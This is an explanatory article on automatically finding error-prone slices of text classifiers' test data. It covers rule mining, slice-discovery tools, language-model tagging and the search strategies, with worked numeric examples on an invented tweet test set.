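# Finding the inputs on which text classifiers fail by rule mining and slice discovery, and where the results mislead

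## What the search for error-prone groups takes in and gives back

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels a tweet positive, negative or neutral, and a toxicity classifier labels a comment toxic or harmless. Developers test a classifier on a test set of texts that they kept out of its training, each with a label that people have already settled on as correct. Each text gets an error indicator, which is 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of these indicators over the test set is the baseline error rate. Accuracy is the remainder, so a baseline error rate of 20% means an accuracy of 80%.

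An average like this can hide large differences between groups. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from census records. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the paper scores it by log loss, which is zero for perfect predictions and about 0.69 for pure guessing. The average loss over all 30,000 people was 0.35, which looks tolerable. It was 0.22 for women and 0.41 for men. For the roughly 400 people with doctorates it was 0.56, which is not far from guessing.

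In text data, the groups are often defined by a single word. Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022) demonstrate *iSEA*, a tool for analysing the errors of language models, on a publicly available sentiment model from 2020 and a set of tweets from 2017. One of the groups with a high error rate was tweets containing "isis". The word pushed the model towards the label "negative", although several of the tweets only passed on news stories and were neutral.

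A slice is a group of examples that share a description, such as tweets containing "isis". Many authors call this a "subpopulation" or "subgroup". A slice-discovery method is any automatic procedure that takes a labelled test set with the classifier's predictions and returns slices where errors are unusually frequent.

### One example in numbers

In an invented test set of 2,400 tweets, a sentiment classifier mislabels 480. The word "bank" occurs in 120 of the tweets, and the classifier mislabels 36 of those.

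| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "bank" | 36 | 84 | 120 | 30% |
| Does not contain "bank" | 444 | 1,836 | 2,280 | 19.5% |
| All tweets | 480 | 1,920 | 2,400 | 20% |

A condition is a single yes/no test on an example, such as "contains the word bank". A rule is one or more conditions joined by "and", and the examples that pass all of them form the rule's slice. So "contains bank" is a rule with one condition, and "contains bank and contains river" is a rule with two. Any condition or rule the search examines is a candidate, whether or not it appears in the results.

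The support of a rule is the number of examples it matches (here 120), or that number as a share of the test set (here 5%). The error-rate difference is the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it, which for "bank" is 30% minus 19.5%, or 10.5 percentage points.

Authors differ on what to subtract. Chung and colleagues compare a slice with its "counterpart", the rest of the data, while Yuan and colleagues compare it with the baseline error rate, which includes the slice itself. For a small slice the choice hardly matters: "bank" stands 10.5 points above the rest and 10 points above the baseline. For a large one it matters a lot. If half of the 2,400 tweets had an error rate of 30%, the other half would need to have 10% to keep the average at 20%, and the same slice would then stand 20 points above the rest but only 10 above the baseline. In general, if *s* is the slice's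 share of the test set,

difference from the baseline = (1 − *s*) × difference from the rest.

These definitions are still used on newer models. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, use the same error indicator and the same inside-minus-outside subtraction, which they call "lift", on Claude Haiku 4.5. Their task is question answering, so the indicator marks a wrong answer instead of a wrong label. The model had to find a code in a document full of linked tables. It failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, a difference of 57.5 percentage points. The researchers had made the long-chain questions harder on purpose. The "bank" slice shows a weaker effect. At the baseline rate, its 120 tweets would produce 24 errors, but there are 36. A significance test is needed to judge whether the twelve extra errors could be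 due to chance.

### Predicting the errors

Once the classifier has made its predictions, the search no longer needs it. The search takes in a table with one row per tweet, one column for each condition, and a last column holding the error indicator. Predicting the last column from the others is itself a classification problem, and Yuan and colleagues describe their search that way. The task is to predict whether the classifier got a tweet's sentiment wrong.

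In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) run a trained system on validation data that it has not trained on, record which answers are right, describe each example by a set of "meta-features", and learn readable rules that predict failure from those features. One system they analyzed was ViLBERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about pictures. An early version of their method, applied to another system for the same task, produced the rule that if the question starts with "How many" and the answer is greater than 2, the system is probably wrong. From this rule, a developer would suspect that the system cannot count and could investigate that next.

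A toy example from Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, makes the logic easy to check by hand. A system answers five questions about pictures and gets three wrong:

- "How many ducks are in the picture?" (wrong)
- "What are the ducks eating?" (wrong)
- "How many roosters are in the puddle?" (wrong)
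- "Do you see ducks in the puddle?" (right)
- "Are there many ducks playing?" (right)

"Ducks" occurs in four of the five questions, more often than any other distinctive word, but the system gets two of those four right, so the word doesn't help predict errors. "Many" is a better predictor, with two errors in three questions. "How" and "many" occur together in two questions, and the system fails on both. Five examples are too few to prove anything, but they show why the table has to include the right answers as well as the wrong ones, and why it may be useful to search for combinations of conditions.

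The search needs only the table, so it works on any classifier, including one whose inner workings are secret. But it is also limited to what the table records. If sarcasm causes half of the errors and no column records it, the search can only find words that happen to occur with sarcasm.

For the second problem, though, a rule can be useful even if it scores poorly on accuracy, the usual standard for classification. Suppose someone used the "bank" rule to predict an error on every tweet with "bank" and a correct label on every other tweet. These predictions would be right for 36 of the 120 tweets with "bank" and 1,836 of the other 2,280, or 78% of all tweets. Someone who never predicted an error would be right 80% of the time. Yet a developer may well want to know that the classifier's error rate is 30% on tweets with "bank", compared with 20% overall.

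The distinction between rules that predict and rules that describe is an old one in data mining. *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery* (Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb, 2009) illustrates it with a manufacturer who wants to know when machines break down in order to understand what leads to breakdowns and how to avoid them, rather than to forecast the next one. A descriptive rule can therefore be judged on its own, and a set of such rules need not account for every case.

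In practice, the rules usually do not cover all of a model's errors. Gao and colleagues obtained 404 rules for ViLBERT, which together covered 14.1% of its errors. For RoBERTa, a language model that they tested on common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8%. They accepted low coverage because a precise account of some errors served their purpose better than a loose account of all of them. A search returns a list of rules, each with its support, its error rate and often a measure of statistical significance. Most of the errors may lie outside every rule on the list, and a person still has to work out why the errors inside a slice occur.

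### Why automate it

The traditional alternative is to read the errors. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that ten papers using this method covered between 50 and 200 errors each, 85.5 on average, and often less than 5% of the model's errors. In the invented test set, someone who read 85 of the 480 errors would see about six tweets with "bank", which would be easy to overlook.

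Sorting errors by hand is also hard to repeat. Wu and colleagues gave participants in a user study the same written description of an error type, taken from a published analysis, and asked them to reproduce the group of errors it described. The participants' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

Reading only a model's errors can also mislead. Wu and colleagues studied BiDAF, a 2016 network that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. Four of their ten participants independently suspected that "distractors" threw it off, so that when asked for a person, for example, it would pick the wrong person from the passage. The 192 errors that fitted this description, 5.7% of the total, seemed to support them. But BiDAF gave exactly the right phrase 79% of the time when the passage held a possible distractor, compared with 68% overall. When its answer was at least of the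 right type, the figure rose to 88%. The model handled this group better than average, and the participants who had believed in distractors dropped or revised the idea.

Errudite, which Wu and colleagues built, has a query language in which the user defines a group exactly ("questions longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long questions"). The program then collects every example that fits, whether the model got it right or wrong. This improves on reading samples, and it may be all that anyone needs to test a suspicion. Yuan and colleagues' main objection is that the user must already have the suspicion, so a developer who never thinks of "bank" will never search for it. Chung and colleagues similarly argue that machine learning practitioners may know too little about the subject of the data to name every important weak slice in advance, even after exploring the data for a long time.

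An automatic search tries every word in turn, so it doesn't require a prior guess about where the classifier fails. But it tests so many words that some will look error-prone by chance alone, which is hardly a problem when someone tests a single hypothesis.

### Rule first or group first

The methods described so far start with a rule that describes a group, collect the examples that meet it, and count the errors. Other methods first group similar examples, usually by clustering, and then look for a description of each group.

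Rule-first methods have the advantage of exact descriptions. Anyone can apply "contains bank" to next month's tweets and get the slice that the rule defines. A description attached to a finished group may fit it only roughly. Yuan and colleagues raise this objection to FairVis, an earlier tool that clusters tabular data and then summarises each cluster by its dominant features. Clustering can also group examples by similarities unrelated to the model's errors. When Chung and colleagues tried plain clustering as a comparison, the clusters had, on average, hardly more loss than the rest of the data.

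In text, however, errors can share an idea but almost no words. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered Montreal. It also answered that a person moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south. Both answers are wrong, and in both cases the colder city is further south. The questions share the word "north", but a rule based on that word would also match many questions unrelated to cold cities. Grouping by meaning might put the two errors together.

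Some slices are easier to find than others. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover slices that people had already defined in a collection of online comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 and human judgements on selected examples. In one of their set-ups, a few hundred judgements were enough to recognise slices such as "female" and "christian" with high accuracy. Recognition of slices defined by reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", did not improve significantly with fewer than 1,000 judgements. They explain this by the identity slices' distinctive vocabulary. If so, a search over words also has a good chance of finding the slices that are easiest to find by grouping.

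### Where the methods come from

The rule-first methods come from the analysis of supermarket receipts. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, looked for regularities such as "90% of purchases that include bread and butter also include milk". The same kind of rule describes errors if "the classifier is wrong" replaces milk. Their "confidence", the 90% in this example, is then the error rate inside the slice, which is 30% for "bank". Their "support" counts only the cases that meet both halves of the rule, which would be the 36 mislabelled tweets out of 2,400, whereas Yuan and colleagues would count all 120 tweets in the slice.

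Subgroup discovery, which Willi Klösgen and Stefan Wrobel defined in 1996 and 1997, looks for groups that are as large as possible and as unusual as possible in some property of interest. In work from 2014, Duivesteijn and Thaele used a classifier's performance as that property, and they summarised the work in *Understanding Where Your Classifier Does (Not) Work* (2015). Their classifier sorted particle showers recorded by a gamma-ray telescope. Chung and colleagues followed in 2018 with Slice Finder. Hedderich and colleagues point out that both teams had evaluated their methods only on data with fewer than 50 features, whereas in text every word in the vocabulary can be a feature. Hedderich and colleagues published their own method for text in October 2021. Gao and colleagues published theirs in January 2022, and iSEA appeared in March 2022.

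Research in the older line continues. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches tabular data for subgroups on which a two-class classifier does unusually well or badly, and *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025) extends the idea to classifiers with more than two classes and to models that predict numbers. Papers in this line use "selector" for what text researchers call a condition, "pattern" for a rule, and "cover" for the set of examples in a slice.

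## How text is turned into candidate conditions

Before a search can start, someone has to decide which columns the table will have. A census record already has columns such as age and education, but a tweet is just a string of characters, so its columns, which are yes/no questions about the text, have to be created.

### Words, phrases and word lists

The simplest conditions are based on words. In iSEA, Yuan and colleagues use single words, two-word phrases ("want to") and three-word phrases ("want to be"), and call all of them tokens. Each token gets a column that records whether each text contains it. Phrases are useful for identifying people by their full names. For example, one rule that iSEA returned for the 2020 sentiment model was "contains kim jong un", a name missing from the model's training data. A rule with only "kim" would also have matched tweets about other people named Kim.

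Different forms of a word, such as "island" and "islands", would normally get separate columns. Lemmatization reduces both to the dictionary form, "island". Yuan and colleagues include this step in their published code, as do Gao and colleagues.

Synonyms can be combined into one condition. Yuan and colleagues use the term "concept" for a list of related words, such as "delicious", "tasty" and "yummy", and a text meets the condition if it contains any of them. If three words each occur in 40 reviews, they may be too rare to judge separately, but the list could match up to 120 reviews. In iSEA, users have to write the list themselves, mostly to test a suspicion they already have. Premise, which Hedderich and colleagues published in 2021, can find such alternatives automatically.

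Conditions that test for single words are exact, but they ignore context. Yuan and colleagues compare "This is not her best work" with a recommendation that begins "This is her best work" and ends "not to be missed". Both contain "not", "her", "best" and "work", so any rule made of those single words matches both. A condition on the phrase "not her" would separate them, but it would miss "not really her best work".

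Very common words can make rules hard to interpret. One of the three engineers who tried iSEA had this problem with rules containing prepositions. Yuan and colleagues note that "from" and "after" can indicate trouble with places and times, though other prepositions may be noise. Gao and colleagues remove stopwords, the most frequent function words. But many standard stopword lists include "not", and removing it makes the two sentences about her best work look even more alike.

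### Properties of the whole text

Other conditions describe the text as a whole, such as its length, number of adjectives or share of pronouns. For tasks with two texts, word overlap is another candidate. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Yuan and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, for this task on government documents and tested it on travel writing. Of the properties they measured, low word overlap was associated with the highest error rate.

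A numeric property, such as length, has to be turned into yes/no conditions before a rule can use it. iSEA cuts each property at its 10th and 90th percentiles and calls the three ranges low, medium and high, because a reader can't tell from a condition such as "longer than 23 words" whether 23 words is long for the test set. In a test set of 2,400 tweets, "low length" would mean roughly the 240 shortest.

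These cuts are easy to read, but they can hide a problem that starts at a different threshold. Suppose a classifier does poorly on the longest quarter of tweets. The "high" range covers only the longest tenth, so the rest of that quarter falls into the medium range, which holds 80% of the data. Ties can also make a cut impossible. If half of the tweets contain no pronouns, the 10th percentile for pronoun count is zero, and no cut can separate the lowest tenth.

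Developers often use such properties, probably because a few lines of code can compute them. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing model evaluations, and found 17 kinds of slicing criteria. Almost all were labels already in the data, such as the language of the text, or simple calculations, such as its length.

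### Broader categories from a dictionary

Gao and colleagues add columns for parts of speech and for hypernyms, which are broader terms for a word. They look up every noun and verb in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and go up as many as four levels. One rule for RoBERTa, the language model they tested on common-sense questions, picks out questions whose correct answer contains an "American state". The model got 70% of these questions wrong. A search for a single word would not group "Texas" with "Kentucky", but the two share this hypernym.

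The higher levels can be harder to use. Another rule for RoBERTa combined "where" with "chordate", the zoological group that includes all vertebrates. Its examples were questions about where birds live, which few developers would guess from the rule. Looking up words out of context also produces false matches. For ViLBERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, one rule covered questions that begin "where are the" and mention clothing. It matched "Where are the boys in soccer uniforms?" but also "Where are the zip ties?", presumably because WordNet classes "tie" as clothing.

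These columns hold counts, unlike iSEA's word columns, and the rule learner chooses a threshold. In the raw output, "question_year > 1.0" means that words under the heading "year" occur at least twice in the question.

### Why iSEA leaves out negated conditions

iSEA allows the condition "contains not" but forbids "does not contain blue". Yuan and colleagues argue that the absence of a word is hard to connect to an understandable idea or to a way of improving the model.

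Negated conditions reveal little, at least in rules with one condition. Most words are missing from most texts, so a negated condition usually matches nearly the whole test set, and its error rate must be close to the overall rate. In the invented test set from the previous section, the 2,280 tweets without "bank" have an error rate of 19.5%, against 20% overall.

Negation makes more sense as a second condition. "Contains bank but not river" would help separate financial banks from riverbanks, but iSEA cannot express it. Yuan and colleagues accept that the ban on negation may be unnecessary for other kinds of data. Images are one such case. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an image classifier recognised celebrities as persons. One of the weakest slices was people who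 wear a hat and have no beard. "No beard" describes a visible trait, but here it may partly stand in for "female", since women in hats had an even higher error rate.

### Cutting the vocabulary down

A test set can easily contain 5,000 different words, which form about 12.5 million pairs. Reducing the list to 500 words leaves 124,750 pairs, and reducing it to 100 leaves only 4,950. iSEA and the method of Gao and colleagues therefore both discard most words before searching for combinations.

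iSEA uses a random forest for this. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which predicts an outcome (here, whether the classifier is wrong) by asking a series of yes/no questions. Every tree sees a random sample of the data, and in iSEA it may ask at most three questions in a row. The forest assigns each word an importance, which reflects how much the questions about that word helped to separate errors from correct labels. iSEA keeps the words whose importance is above zero, and Yuan and colleagues report that this usually leaves fewer than 500 tokens. Properties such as length can skip the filter because there are so few of them.

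Gao and colleagues use the chi-square statistic, which scores each column separately. It compares the errors in a group with the number that the baseline would predict. For "bank", the baseline predicts 24 errors in 120 tweets and there are 36. The usual calculation divides the squared difference, 144, by the expected count in each of the four cells of the table (wrong or right, with or without "bank"):

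144/24 + 144/96 + 144/456 + 144/1,824 ≈ 7.9.

A word with the expected number of errors scores zero. Gao and colleagues rank the columns by this score and keep the best 100, a number they chose by trying several.

A filter that scores words one at a time can discard a combination before anyone tests it. Suppose "sick" and "beat" each occur in 400 of the 2,400 tweets, and the classifier mislabels 80 of the 400 tweets containing each word. That 20% error rate matches the baseline, so the filter would drop both words. But the classifier mislabels 60 of the 120 tweets that contain both words, mostly praise for music, which it often mistakes for complaints.

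| | Tweets | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sick" and "beat" | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| "sick" only | 280 | 20 | 7.1% |
| "beat" only | 280 | 20 | 7.1% |
| Neither word | 1,720 | 380 | 22.1% |
| All tweets | 2,400 | 480 | 20% |

The words "sick" and "beat" each have a chi-square score of zero, so both rank at the bottom and the search never examines the pair. A column for the phrase "sick beat" would match some of the tweets that contain both words, but not those with wording like "that beat is sick".

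A forest has a better chance in principle, because a tree can split on "sick" and then split the tweets that contain it on "beat", which separates an error rate of 50% from one of 7.1%. But tree training picks the split that helps most at the current step. Splitting on "sick" first doesn't help at all, so training will pick any word with a slight link to errors instead.

A forest could still find the pair by chance, though this is unlikely. Common forest software chooses each split from a random selection of columns, typically the square root of their number, which is 71 out of 5,000. The probability that the selection includes "sick" at the first split and "beat" at the next is about one in 5,000, and even then "sick" has to give a better split than the other 70 words. Each word might also be kept separately because of a chance split in some tree, as iSEA requires only an importance above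 zero. So a shallow forest will tend to miss a pair when neither word is informative alone and the vocabulary is large. If "sick" by itself had an error rate of 28%, for example, the forest would be much more likely to split on it and then on "beat".

Gao and colleagues' procedure has a partial safeguard. After each round of rule learning, it removes the examples that the new rules cover and chooses the 100 columns again, for up to 50 rounds. Suppose the first round removes 200 tweets that contain neither "sick" nor "beat", and the classifier got 140 of them wrong. The remaining 2,200 tweets have a baseline error rate of 15.5%. Tweets with "sick" still have an error rate of 20%, so the word's chi-square score rises from zero to about 7.7, and it may now be chosen. Whether it is chosen depends on which other rules the learner finds first.

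### Conditions judged by a language model

A language model can answer questions about a text that can't be settled with a word list, such as whether a review discusses a hotel's location. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to do this. The user supplies a criterion, such as "Muslim", which the program turns into the question "Is the text related to Muslim?" In the best fully automatic set-up, GPT-4 Turbo first answers the question for eight varied texts. These answers become examples in a prompt for Flan-T5-XXL, a smaller and cheaper model, which answers yes or no for every text in the data.

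A keyword can miss most of the texts about a topic. In a small set of test texts about hotels, the word "location" appeared in about 6% of those that were about location. Yang and colleagues then read 30% of the texts in that slice and wrote a better pattern, with alternatives such as "walk", "far from" and "neighborhood", but it still found only 65% of the slice.

On 26 slices from four datasets, SemSlicer achieved an average F1 score of 71.6% in the automatic set-up and 75.9% when a person helped to write the question. F1 combines precision (the share of tagged texts that belong to the slice) with recall (the share of texts in the slice that get tagged). Scores varied widely between slices. The automatic set-up scored 97% on book reviews but 30% on online comments that mention men.

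Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were probably errors in the human labels. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in four slices but human annotators had not, and judged that 24 of them did belong. The annotators had missed indirect references, such as "scripture" for Christians. The wording of a criterion can also bring in texts the user doesn't want. A researcher who tried the tool asked for texts about gender and got many that only contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalance, and a second run with that criterion worked much better.

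Tagging 6,000 comments for one condition cost between $0.26 and $1.70 without human help, by their estimate, against $432 for paid annotators. At those prices, tagging the same comments for 500 conditions would cost $130 to $850, which is affordable. Both models are now obsolete, and the accuracy figures in particular may understate what current models can do.

People can also do some of the tagging. Zhang and colleagues had people judge the comments for which the program's predictions were least certain, and on several slices this reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available membership labels.

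SemSlicer still needs someone to name the criterion. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose the criteria as well, for images. It prompts the model to say how pairs of images differ and which features might make the task difficult. The attributes concern the main object (its colour or pose), the background (how cluttered it is) or the whole image (its sharpness). The model then drafts a list of tags for each attribute, extends the list after looking at some of the data, and gives every image one tag from each list.

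The fixed list is meant to keep tags consistent. An earlier version of the method tagged age as "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices. *HiBug2* asks the model to check its attributes for overlap and adds the tag "not visible" for features that an image may lack.

Language models can also name features that another program has found. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label groups of words in context, then shows it the label and the examples again and asks it to keep, replace or reject the label. Some labels were still inaccurate, so the researchers rewrote those they could correct and discarded the rest.

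### What wrong tags do to the error rate

"Contains bank" is true or false, and a computer can settle it without error. A model's tag may be wrong, and then the slice contains examples that don't belong. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 50% on the examples that truly belong to a slice and 20%, roughly the baseline, on all others. If 30% of the tagged examples are intruders, the measured error rate is

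0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%.

The slice still looks weak, but less so than it is. Missed members have a similar effect on the other side, because they raise the error rate of the untagged examples. Let *a* be the share of tagged examples that belong and *b* the share of untagged examples that don't. If tagging mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, then

measured difference = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true difference.

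With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.98, a true difference of 30 percentage points is measured as 20.4. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the tag carries no information and the measured difference is zero.

Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrongly tagged images rarely change a slice's average. That holds for large slices with one reliable tag, but their experiments use slices defined by three tags and allow slices as small as ten images. If each tag were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, only 73% of the images in such a slice would have all three tags right. This is close to the example above, and it would mean that two or three images in a slice of ten didn't belong there.

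In Yang and colleagues' test of SemSlicer, the toxicity classifier was wrong on 6.5% of all comments. Its error rate on comments about gay people was 17.2% according to the human labels but 12.2% according to SemSlicer's tags. For comments about Black people, the figures were 25% and 21%. Tagging errors don't always dilute a slice's error rate, though. For comments about white people, the rate was 18.6% by the human labels and 21.9% by SemSlicer's tags. Despite these differences, SemSlicer's tags identified all seven slices where accuracy was significantly below average by the human labels, with one false alarm.

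With estimates of *a* and *b*, one can try to undo the distortion. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a correction which, in the notation used here, is

corrected error rate = (*b* × tagged rate − (1 − *a*) × untagged rate) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

In the example, the tagged rate is 41% and the untagged rate is 20.6%, and the formula gives a corrected rate of 50%. The estimates of *a* and *b* come from checking 60 examples per tag. With a sample of that size, a share of 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points, and an error that large would shift the corrected rate here by two or three points.

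Their experiments concern images and artificial tables, not text. On about 200,000 celebrity photographs, they used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, to tag hats, beards, age and so on. The photographs also have human labels, so the true error rates are known. These are the seven slices that their final method ranked as weakest:

| Slice | Measured with CLIP's tags | Corrected | True |
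|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no eyeglasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The measured error rates are all too low, by 16 points on average. The corrected rates are off by about 10 points on average, and six of the seven are too high. Some of this overestimation may come from how the slices were chosen, since ranking by corrected error favours slices whose correction was too large. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider it safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it.

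The correction can also expose a useless tag. Without the correction, the weakest slice was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin. In the corrected search, a check on tag quality marked the slice as invalid, and it was discarded.

The formula assumes that the classifier's error rate on a slice's true members is the same whether or not the tagger tagged them, and that the same is true for non-members. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold. The assumption could also fail in text. If sarcastic comments mislead both the tagger and the classifier, the classifier will make more errors on the members the tagger missed than on those it caught, and the corrected error rate will be too low.

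## How combinations of conditions are searched

Even a list filtered down to 500 words yields 124,750 possible rules with two conditions and about 20.7 million with three. Search methods differ mainly in which of these rules they skip, and a method that skips the wrong rules can miss the slice that a developer most needs to see.

Three slices of the invented test set of 2,400 tweets, where the baseline error rate is 20%, help to compare the methods. Suppose that 40 of the 120 tweets with "bank" also contain "river", and that the classifier mislabels 24 of those 40, or 60%. It mislabels only 12 of the other 80, or 15%, so the tweets that contain both words are what raise the error rate for "bank" above the baseline.

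| Slice | Tweets | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| "bank" and "river" | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| "sick" and "beat" | 120 | 60 | 50% |

### Testing every combination

iSEA takes the most direct route. After the random forest has shortened the word list, Yuan and colleagues compute the error rate of every remaining condition and of combinations of two or three. They keep a rule if its error rate is above the baseline and its slice holds at least 5% of the test set. Significance tests come last, and the output is a list of the rules with their error rates.

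This search finds every qualifying rule that can be built from the columns it is given. It doesn't have to check all 20.7 million triples, because a combination of words can't appear in more tweets than its rarest word does. A word found in fewer than 120 of the 2,400 tweets therefore can't be part of any rule with at least 5% support. If only 60 words are common enough, they form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, which a laptop can check quickly.

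The two thresholds are crude. "Bank" just meets the 5% requirement, but "bank" and "river" together cover only 1.7% of the tweets and fail it, so the developer sees the slice with the lower error rate and misses the one that explains its errors. The error-rate threshold removes very little, because a word unrelated to the errors will have an error rate slightly above 20% about half the time. The significance tests therefore have to do most of the filtering. The pair "sick" and "beat" would pass both thresholds, but it is tested only if the forest keeps both words, which is unlikely when neither is informative alone.

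### Splitting the data with a tree

Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues built for tables such as census records, offers two searches. For both, the user sets the number of slices to return and a minimum effect size. The effect size is the difference in average loss between a slice and the rest of the data, measured in standard deviations. With the error indicator as the loss, "bank" has an effect size of about 0.25, "sick" and "beat" together have 0.71, and "bank" and "river" together have 0.91. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A slice must also pass a significance test.

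The first search grows a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. After each level of splits, Slice Finder checks the new parts against the thresholds. It stops when it has enough slices or can't split any further.

A tree puts every example in exactly one part, which is a problem when weak slices overlap. Suppose "refund" and "delay" each occur in 200 tweets, 100 tweets contain both, and the classifier is wrong on 60% of the tweets with either word. If the tree splits on "refund" first, it finds that whole slice but divides the "delay" tweets between two branches. The best slice it can then find for "delay" is "delay but not refund", which has the same 60% error rate but only 100 tweets, half the support of the full "delay" slice. The description also wrongly suggests that the absence of "refund" matters.

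The tree's output on real data is awkward in the same way. On the census data, its first slice was the 14,065 married people. The next used four conditions to describe seven people: unmarried, with a capital gain of at least $7,298 but less than $8,614, and below a certain level of education. Another of its top five slices contained five people. On a balanced set of 984 credit card transactions, the tree couldn't return more than seven slices because the remaining parts were too small to split.

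### Working through a lattice

Slice Finder's second search allows overlaps. It arranges all possible rules in a lattice, with the one-condition rules in the first row, the two-condition rules in the second, and so on. It then works down the rows:

1. Compute the effect size of every rule in the current row.
2. Test the rules that reach the minimum for significance, largest slices first, and report those that pass.
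3. Add one condition to each rule that was not reported, leaving out any new rule whose slice lies inside a reported one.
4. Go back to the first step with the longer rules, until there are enough slices or no rules remain.

This search reports "refund" and "delay" in full because both are in the first row. It can also find "sick" and "beat", which a tree would probably miss. "Sick" alone has an effect size of zero, so the search extends it.

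The search does not extend a rule it has already reported, because the longer rule would be harder to read and would cover only some of the same examples. Whether this makes it miss a more specific rule depends on the minimum effect size. At 0.2, the search reports "bank" and never examines "bank" with "river". At 0.4, the value in several of Chung and colleagues' experiments, "bank" falls below the minimum, so the search extends it and finds "bank" with "river". Slice Finder has a slider for this setting, and the example is a good reason to try more than one value.

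The stopping rule can also hide combinations, because the search ends at the first row if that row supplies as many slices as the user wants. On the census data, the search reached the next row only when the user requested at least 70 slices. The first five slices it reported each had a single condition, and three of them were "married", "husband" and "wife", which must describe largely the same people. Leaving out longer rules does not prevent this kind of repetition.

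Chung and colleagues compared the searches by planting weak slices in artificial data. Each example had two features, and the model initially labelled every example correctly. The researchers chose random slices, some overlapping, and flipped each correct label inside them with 50% probability, so the model did no better there than guessing. The lattice search consistently recovered the affected examples more accurately than the tree, and both did much better than k-means clustering. The ranking was the same when they planted slices in the census data. Scores there were lower, partly because the searches also found weak slices already in the data, which counted as mistakes.

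These experiments compare tree search with lattice search fairly, but their comparison of rules with clusters is less fair, because every planted slice was defined by one or two conditions, which is the form a rule search looks for.

Neither of the rule searches was always faster. The tree search was faster for fewer than five slices, slower after that as the tree had to grow deeper, and faster again once the lattice search had to start on its next row. Sampling saved much more time than choosing the faster search. On 1/128 of the census data, roughly 230 people, each search ran about a hundred times faster and still reached an accuracy of 0.88 measured against its own results on the full data. Very large slices such as "married" probably account for much of that agreement, since a slice of 100 people would have only about one person in such a sample.

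### Ranking by a score

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to both of the lattice search's shortcuts. They argue that refusing to extend a reported rule may hide the slices with the largest errors, and that stopping after a row gives no guarantee of finding the worst slices overall. Their method gives every slice a score and returns the slices with the highest scores, whatever the number of conditions. If *n* is the size of the test set and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1,

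score = *α* × (slice error rate / baseline error rate − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (*n* / slice size − 1).

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. For "bank", the error rate is 1.5 times the baseline and the test set is 20 times the size of the slice, so the brackets come to 0.5 and 19. With *α* = 0.5, the score is

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 19 = −9.25,

and with *α* = 0.95 it is

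0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 19 = −0.475.

SliceLine reports only slices with a score above zero, so it would leave out "bank" at both settings.

Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two parts as balanced at a weight of 0.5, the value in their pseudocode, but no slice can score above zero at that weight. For example, a slice with 5% of the tweets can have at most 20 times the baseline error rate, and only if it contains every error in the test set, so the first bracket never exceeds the second. Their experiments use 0.95 by default, which allows scores above zero, but a slice with 5% of the tweets still needs more than twice the baseline error rate, or over 40% in this test set.

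A small change in the weight can reverse the ranking:

| Slice | Score at *α* = 0.95 | Score at *α* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" | −0.475 | 0.305 |
| "bank" and "river" | −1.05 | 1.39 |
| "sick" and "beat" | 0.475 | 1.295 |

At 0.95, SliceLine would report only "sick" and "beat". At 0.99, it would report all three slices, with the smallest first. Chung and colleagues considered a weighted sum of this kind but rejected it because users would find it hard to know how to weigh size against loss. The table supports that objection. It also supports Sagadeeva and Boehm's complaint, since the score at 0.99 ranks the riverbanks above "bank", while Slice Finder at a low threshold would never have evaluated them.

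### Skipping combinations without losing any

Scoring every combination would take too long, so SliceLine first rules out those that can't score high enough. It uses counts to do this, because a slice with two conditions has no more tweets, and no more errors, than either condition has by itself. Error rates wouldn't work because they can rise when a condition is added, as they do when "river" is added to "bank".

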